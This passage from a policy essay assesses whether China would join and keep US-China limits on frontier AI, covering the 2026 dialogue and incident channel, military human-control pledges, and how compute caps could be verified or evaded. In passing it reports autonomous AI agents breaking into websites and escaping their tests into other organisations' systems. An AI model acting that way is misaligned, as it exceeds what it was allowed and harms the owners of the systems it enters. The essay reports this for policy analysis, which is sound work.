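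Johnston's account of mimicking would predict something similar, since newcomers to a negotiation tend to send generalists and develop specialists later. But China already had specialists. The head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department co-chaired an AI dialogue with Britain in May 2025, according to the ministry. China's arms control officials, whose predecessors Johnston studied, did not lead the Geneva talks.

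### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, and both governments reported that the two had affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with a later agreement, evidently the one reached in Lima.

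The statement was not a treaty, and no country can verify it without access to another's command systems. It required little of China at the time, because China could not quickly fire the warheads it keeps in storage. It would require more if China prepared to launch on warning of an attack, because a commander with only minutes to decide has more reason to rely on a machine. Whether China repeated the promise at that point would be better evidence of its beliefs than the original statement is.

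At a conference in Seoul two months before Lima, about 60 governments endorsed a non-binding plan for the military use of AI, but China declined. Johnston's theory would suggest that China was more likely to commit in Seoul, where the audience was far larger than in Lima. But roughly a third of the governments at the conference did not endorse the plan either, so China was not isolated.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

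Official talks then stopped for two years. They resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

The talks began when they did partly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Geopolitechs compares its effect on Washington to that of the Cuban Missile Crisis and suggests several reasons why American officials wanted China involved. If only American developers had to pass safety reviews before releasing models, Chinese developers would catch up faster. If only the United States restricted access to such models, criminals could get them from China. Because American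 interests explain much of why the talks began, China's agreement to attend is weak evidence of a change in Beijing.

The first meeting took place in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders' summit followed a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government then published:

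| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Other commitment | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The two texts differ only in the name they use. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for all AI, but the Chinese text does not use it. Both texts have little detail, and neither mentions limits on AI development.

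Neither government has said what would count as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The two countries do need a way to report incidents. In 2026 OpenAI admitted that its autonomous agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche raises the danger that if American AI agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack.

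An AI hotline would help only if both sides answered it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel could also place a substantial burden on China if it required China to report failures inside its own laboratories to its main rival. The United States could check those reports only when an incident reached foreign networks.

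The governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and described the talks with Washington as one important pathway, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

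Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a more ambitious agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article proposes that China and the United States first agree on which risks are serious and what counts as a severe loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The last item would make reporting through the channel an obligation with a penalty. The article cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, but it is not an official offer. It also calls for more countries to have a say, which Washington has already rejected.

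The next round was set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. In the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. A shared rule on testing would be the first part of the dialogue to affect what developers do, but an exchange of best practices is much weaker than a rule.

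### Military AI at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day they and Putin issued their declaration on nuclear risks. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

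No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA, the American government broadcaster. In the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi had made the same appeal to all countries in October 2023. The Chinese ministry's account names no limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on a Czech news site.

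Bessent may have accurately described a promise that Beijing preferred not to write down, or he may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. Even if his account is accurate, how much the promise would restrict an army depends on definitions that neither government has given. A commander is "involved" whether approving a whole operation or every strike, but requiring approval of every strike would slow an army down far more. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

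China has used narrow definitions before. In 2018, at UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could switch off once launched and that could learn beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted very little.

The United States is partly responsible for the missing text, since it did not offer China a binding agreement to refuse. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

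| Commitment or proposal | Written? | Binding? | Can others check it? | Burden on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | Yes, by China | No | No | None that is definite |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Yes, by 28 countries and the EU | No | No | None that is definite |
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | Yes, in each government's account | No | No | Small while warheads are in storage |
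| Action plan and proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2025) | Yes, by China | No | No | Small, mainly the expense of hosting |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, in each government's summary | No | Only if an incident spreads abroad | Unknown until the two sides define an incident |
| Human involvement in military operations (November 2026) | Only as general words about human control | No | No | Small or large, depending on the definition |

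Both readings predict that China would accept nearly all of the items in the table, so the table is weak evidence for either. The incident channel is the most likely to become informative, because it is the only item that could oblige China to disclose something it would rather hide.

### Scientists, companies and regulators

AI has a counterpart to the few officials Johnston studied at the ASEAN Regional Forum, but most of its members are scientists. Chinese and Western researchers have met since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several of the West's most prominent AI researchers signed a statement of red lines, one of which was that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval.

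Other meetings involve security experts. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) runs a dialogue with Americans that held its thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025. The more than 30 participants included Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They worked on a framework for ranking AI risks and on what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Government agencies joined a separate dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, which also covered trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

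These meetings are small, bring the same people back and have no gains to divide, so on Johnston's theory they should favour persuasion. But the scientists who attend may be those who were already worried. Showing that the meetings persuaded them would require evidence of what they believed before they first attended.

Chinese institutions have also adopted the vocabulary of AI safety. In May 2024 the Chinese company Zhipu joined Western companies in pledging in Seoul not to develop or release a model if they could not bring its risks below a set threshold. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to maintain safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the government safety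 institutes in Britain and the United States.

China's binding AI rules focus on services offered to the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The official standard requires a test bank of at least 2,000 questions, many of them about politically forbidden content. Regulators enforce these rules, and they are a real burden on companies. But the rules do not apply to models that a laboratory trains and keeps to itself, and a limit on frontier AI would have to start with those models. A voluntary framework from a national standards committee, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, does discuss the loss of human control.

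### How far do they reach decision-makers?

Some of these people have official standing. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance. Yao is well known to the leadership, and Xi wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his teaching. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response. The leadership has heard the argument, though not necessarily from these people, and Xi insisted just as strongly that China should lead in the technology.

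Lower-level officials appear less interested. In May 2026 Geopolitechs described Chinese policymakers and companies in the unofficial talks as concerned mostly with chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. The Americans wanted to discuss models that deceive people or escape control. The two sides still understood "AI safety" differently two and a half years after the Bletchley Declaration.

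The agenda that Yuyuan Tantian published in September was closer to the American one. Two of its items, ranking risks and defining loss of control, match what the Tsinghua group had discussed ten months earlier, and its author had interviewed a leading participant in the unofficial talks. This is consistent with Johnston's theory, in which ideas travel from small meetings to people around the negotiators. But both items have simpler explanations. Ranking AI by risk had been Chinese policy since Xi's initiative of 2023. And during the summer of 2026 American AI agents had broken out of their tests and into other organisations' systems, so Chinese officials did not need the unofficial talks to learn what loss of control meant.

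The choice of negotiators also limits what the scientists can achieve. Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads both the trade talks and the dialogue for China, and preparations run through the trade mechanism. He sits on the Politburo, so an argument that convinced him would reach the top leadership at once. But he also has to settle a tariff dispute with the same people, which leaves the scientists little room to persuade him. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

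### The suspicion that safety is a pretext

Many Chinese experts doubt that American concern about AI safety is sincere. According to Geopolitechs, they argue that Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is large, in both cases to keep others from acquiring a strategic technology it already has. Some also ask why the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law, should lead the discussion, and say it could restrain its own companies first if it fears their models. China applies the same logic to nuclear talks with its "deep cuts first" condition.

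In September 2026, Chinese state media dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings about AI as fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews. Experts quoted in People's Daily's *AI for Good* accused American companies and politicians of obstructing cooperation by smearing China's AI industry. Trump, meanwhile, called the same fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China. His accusation contradicts the one in Chinese state media, and Chinese scientists such as Yao, who had no American advantage to protect, had signed similar warnings.

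The suspicion is still partly reasonable. The latest American chip curbs came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the day after the meeting Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead. A Chinese official could easily conclude that Washington puts its lead ahead of safety. But a government could want both, and the curbs do not show that the dangers are invented.

Checking a frontier model properly may require access to its code, its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts see joint testing as a possible cover for spying, and that such deep inspection would probably be unacceptable to Beijing. Tests that only examine a model's answers would be easier to accept, but may be too shallow to verify a promise. American companies would have similar objections to Chinese inspectors. Chinese analysts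 also worry that a deal between only China and the United States would damage China's claim to speak for developing countries.

Their remaining worry is that an American promise might not outlast the president who made it. China saw this happen with the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. China was a party to it, and Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance.

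## What does each reading predict if China were bound by AI limits?

China has seen Washington abandon agreements, so a forecast about an AI treaty has to cover how China would react to an American breach as well as whether China would comply. The forecast also depends on the kind of limit, and four examples cover most of the range.

An unverified pledge would be a joint promise not to train models above an agreed size, with nobody checking compliance. A verified cap on both leaders would set a ceiling below what American and Chinese developers now use, and inspectors would check it, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A cap that fixes the present gap would give American developers a higher ceiling than Chinese ones, to keep the United States about seven months ahead. A ban on one dangerous use, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, would not restrict training.

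The socialization reading makes two different predictions about a limit that China could break in secret. Officials who had been persuaded by argument would keep it even if nobody could check, while officials who merely wanted approval would comply only where others could see them.

| Stage | Reading | Unverified pledge | Verified cap on both | Cap that fixes the gap | Ban on one use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
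| Joining | Socialization | Signs | Signs if refusing would isolate it | Refuses a lower rank | Signs |
| | Instrumental | Signs | Refuses while it hopes to catch up | Refuses unless well paid | Signs |
| Declaring | Socialization | Reports its large training runs | Lists all its chips, including smuggled ones | Lists all its chips | Says which decisions need a human |
| | Instrumental | Gives a general assurance | Lists what satellites would find | Lists what satellites would find | Defines the use narrowly |
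| Admitting inspectors | Socialization | Invites some visits | Accepts them, even at short notice | Accepts them if American sites are as open | Explains its procedures |
| | Instrumental | Invites nobody | Accepts them at declared sites only | Accepts them at declared sites only | Keeps them out |
| When it could evade | Socialization | Obeys if persuaded, cheats if it only wanted approval | The same | The same | The same |
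| | Instrumental | Cheats when useful | Cheats at small hidden sites | Cheats at small hidden sites | Automates when speed matters |
| After a US breach | Socialization | Protests and waits | Protests and asks for repairs | Leaves soon, since the terms were unequal | Protests and keeps the ban |
| | Instrumental | Drops the pledge | Suspends its own limit | Suspends its own limit | Copies the breach |
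| Withdrawing | Socialization | Stays | Gives notice after trying to renegotiate | Demands equal terms, then gives notice | Stays |
| | Instrumental | Lets the pledge lapse | Leaves once it has enough chips of its own | Leaves once it could overtake | Keeps the words and reinterprets them |

### Joining and declaring

The two readings differ most on whether China would join the verified cap. The instrumental reading predicts that China will refuse while it hopes to catch up, as McGuire expects, though a legal supply of chips or fear of a much larger American lead might change its mind. On the socialization reading, other states' opinion would matter too. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with a council of only two members, so refusing would embarrass China very little. Holding out would be harder if most of the UN had already backed the cap, as it had backed the test ban by September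 1996. Most of those states could not train a frontier model, so their support would add almost nothing to China's security. If that support changed China's mind, material gain would be a poor explanation.

Both readings expect China to refuse a cap that locks it into second place. A realist would point to the lost chance to overtake the leader, and Johnston could point to the insult of permanently lower status. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five it allowed Britain or the United States, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists blame concessions in arms talks for part of the Soviet Union's decline, which suggests they would resist a ceiling lower than their rival's.

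Under the ban on one use, the two readings would differ only in the conduct they predict. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. If so, keeping a human in each decision will become a greater burden as rivals speed up. The instrumental reading predicts that China would then stretch the meaning of human involvement. Outsiders can't see into a command centre, so they might learn which reading was right only after an accident or a war.

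Chip declarations would give earlier evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. If a Chinese register left out most of those, Washington would have a warning before any forbidden training run began. Smuggled chips would be the hardest for China to list, because listing them would expose its suppliers.

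Under the draft, China could veto an inspection of a suspected site. The instrumental reading predicts that it would do so whenever the site matters. If China cared about its standing, it would hesitate, but only if other states heard about the request.

### How inspectors would check a training cap

Treaty designers usually target compute because frontier training requires it and large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

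Inspectors would start by counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry in which governments report their data centres and the chips inside. Inspectors would visit and check a random sample, and cameras would be used to detect removals. If 5 per cent of a site's chips had disappeared, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing.

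New chips are easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track. China would have to open its chip factories to inspectors or halt production there, just when it is trying to end its dependence on foreign chips.

Chips could also report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world and timing the replies. But a state that extracted a chip's secret key could make another chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought chips secure enough to prevent this were at least two years away.

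Counting chips does not show how they are used, so inspectors would also need records of computing work. An operator would log every job. To check the log, inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If the logged jobs accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would be left for a secret training run.

The accounts of chip use would have to be very exact. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 270,000 of them at full speed, so an operator could hide the run in less than 4 per cent of the month's chip-hours. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would be far easier to audit at such a site, because exceeding it would take all the site's chips about three years.

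Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Such a group could run a model that answers users' questions but could not easily join a large training run, and inspectors could check the wiring without seeing the company's code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), also proposes devices to read the traffic between chips, and sensors to measure the chips' power use. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying would supplement the equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues (2025), concludes that states could check compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The report makes pessimistic assumptions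 about both the technology and the politics.

### Where the checks would fail

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project would take an enormous risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

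Secret sites are the biggest verification gap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by satellite, if the owners did not try to hide them. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. If owners did try to hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that some with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

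The table combines its findings with the time each site would need to exceed three of the ceilings that treaty designers have proposed. The times assume that every chip runs at full speed, so real runs would take longer.

| Hidden site | What an outsider would see | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
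| 1,000 H100s | Cooling equipment like a hotel's or a hospital's | 11 days | 4 months | 30 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 1 day | 11 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | A very large site that is hard to conceal | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

The draft's low ceiling would therefore be the hardest to police. Violators of a higher ceiling would need larger sites, but it would restrain much less research now. Designers would also have to lower any ceiling as algorithms improved, and each reduction would make hidden sites harder to find.

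The estimate of 10,000 comes from a single study of public information. Intelligence agencies may do better. The problem would also shrink if inspectors controlled all new chips, because secret sites could then use only existing chips, which would age.

### What good detection would settle

In the worked example of the compliance rule, where the burden of complying was 10, officials' attachment to the norm affects whether China complies only if inspectors would catch fewer than about 35 per cent of breaches. For China to comply, that attachment has to be worth more than 3.4 if inspectors would catch 20 per cent of breaches, and more than 8 if they would catch none.

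Above 35 per cent, both readings give the same forecast. Large declared data centres would probably be above that level, but small secret ones would be below it.

Nuclear arms control gives some reason for confidence in verification. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the strongest systems had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious cheating, while weaker predecessors missed some. But this record can't include failures that nobody discovered. If the American accusation about June 2020 is true, China conducted a nuclear test below the level the monitoring network was built to detect.

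The ability to detect violations would not settle whether China joins, and it could make joining less likely. An article in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, argues that each added assurance of compliance may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves doubts that domestic opponents can exploit. The Soviet Union and the United States had this problem in 1963, when they failed to agree on how many inspections a full nuclear test ban would need.

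Algorithmic research is much harder to detect than training. A study that Scher cites found that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. If China kept to the training cap for two years while its scientists secretly cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, it could leave the treaty able to train as if it had nine times as many chips.

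Some of that advantage might not appear, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at large scale, and testing them at that scale takes more chips. China would also have to hide the new methods from inspectors who reviewed the code in its declared data centres. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so agencies would have a limited group to watch. He guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls this figure speculative. If AI systems take over the research, a secret project will involve fewer people who might reveal it.

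Scher lists 28 possible checks and expects whistleblowers and intelligence to work best against secret projects. But the chance of detecting a few dozen researchers in a closed laboratory might be close to zero. Their conduct would then depend almost entirely on what they and their superiors believed, and only the persuasion version of the socialization reading predicts that they would comply.

### American breaches and the way out

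If the United States broke a verified cap, the instrumental reading predicts that China would suspend its own limit as soon as it had proof. The socialization reading predicts that China would protest but keep to its limit for a time, as it stayed in the nuclear test moratorium after the United States left the missile defence treaty. But China's warheads still worked when others moved ahead, whereas a few months of AI restraint could put its developers much further behind, so even officials who believed in the limit might not wait long.

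A state that wants to leave legally needs an exit clause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares the terms of earlier treaties, including these:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years at least | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| NPT | 25 years at first, now indefinite | Three months | North Korea left in 2003, but many members do not recognise its exit |
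| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| START | 15 years | Six months | Later treaties replaced it |
| Paris climate agreement | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |

The instrumental reading predicts that governments will formally withdraw mainly from treaties with good verification and quietly evade the rest, because a government that can cheat undetected has no need to withdraw. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but that is consistent with this prediction. Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six months Finke gives.

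For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that members could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice is short because a state outside the treaty might suddenly obtain enough chips to rival the members, and the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. A new organisation would use the five years to propose conditions for raising the ceiling. If the members could not agree on conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it.

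On the instrumental reading, those terms would make China more likely to sign the treaty but less likely to keep it. Finke assumes that members could not switch off each other's chips, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply. China could prepare in secret and give notice of withdrawal once it was ready. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder by requiring a year's notice and the loss of the large chip clusters, but a government that might want to leave would hesitate to sign it.

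The socialization reading is more favorable to limits with a short term. Five years of regular work would give officials time to form habits, and renewal talks would pressure each government by making its choice visible to the others. The 1995 conference that extended the NPT put this kind of pressure on China, and Sha Zukang used it to change minds in Beijing. Finke warns, however, that developers who expected the limits to end would spend the last months preparing to race.

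### Four kinds of advice

The free-market R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing without signing any agreement. It warns that a rival can leave a treaty openly and build faster, as Japan did after 1934, or stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. It supports crisis channels and discussion of shared concerns, which would not slow American companies.

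This advice fits the instrumental reading if verification is hopeless. R Street says nobody could tell an AI research programme that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it. That may be true of a few researchers with eight chips, but inspectors could learn a great deal about a 10,000-chip data centre. Japan's treaty partners also had two years' notice before the limits ended. The Soviet case is a good argument against unverified treaties but a weaker one against treaties with inspectors.

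Others would sign only what they could check. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks whether trust should rest on goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception "harder and more costly". Dong also warns that verification cannot take the politics out of AI and that the record of arms control inspections offers only limited guidance. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that what Washington and Beijing can negotiate will depend largely on what they can verify, and expects that checking only total training compute would not be enough. Signing only what can be checked is sound advice on either reading, but preparing the checks has to start years before anyone signs.

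If the socialization reading is right, governments should also build institutions early. The conditions Johnston describes suggest small technical meetings with the same people each year, starting before there are limits to negotiate. The same overview proposes regular summits where researchers and officials would update their views on risks and standards. Adding more countries and publishing each member's conduct would increase the pressure on a government that cared about its standing. Meetings require little of anyone, and if they led to better inspections, they would help even on the instrumental reading. But China signed the test ban 16 years after it first took a seat in Geneva, and AI may not allow that much time. A sceptic could also object that Chinese delegates might mainly learn about American methods.

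Plans for enforcing AI limits that were designed for other political systems may also fail in China. Some rely on national regulators who can refuse political orders and close a powerful company's project. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials often protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During the anti-smog campaign that began in 2013, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province might similarly protect an AI laboratory even if the national leadership intended to comply. Both readings usually treat China as one actor, so they are poor at predicting this kind of local evasion.

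China's civil nuclear regulators are not independent either, but they have technical expertise and work alongside IAEA inspectors. An AI agreement could similarly use competent Chinese inspectors who have central backing and foreign colleagues, without requiring independence, which China's system will not provide. Central control would help Beijing enforce the limit if it wanted to, but would also make cheating easier to organise if it didn't, so foreign inspectors would still need their own access to the chips and records.
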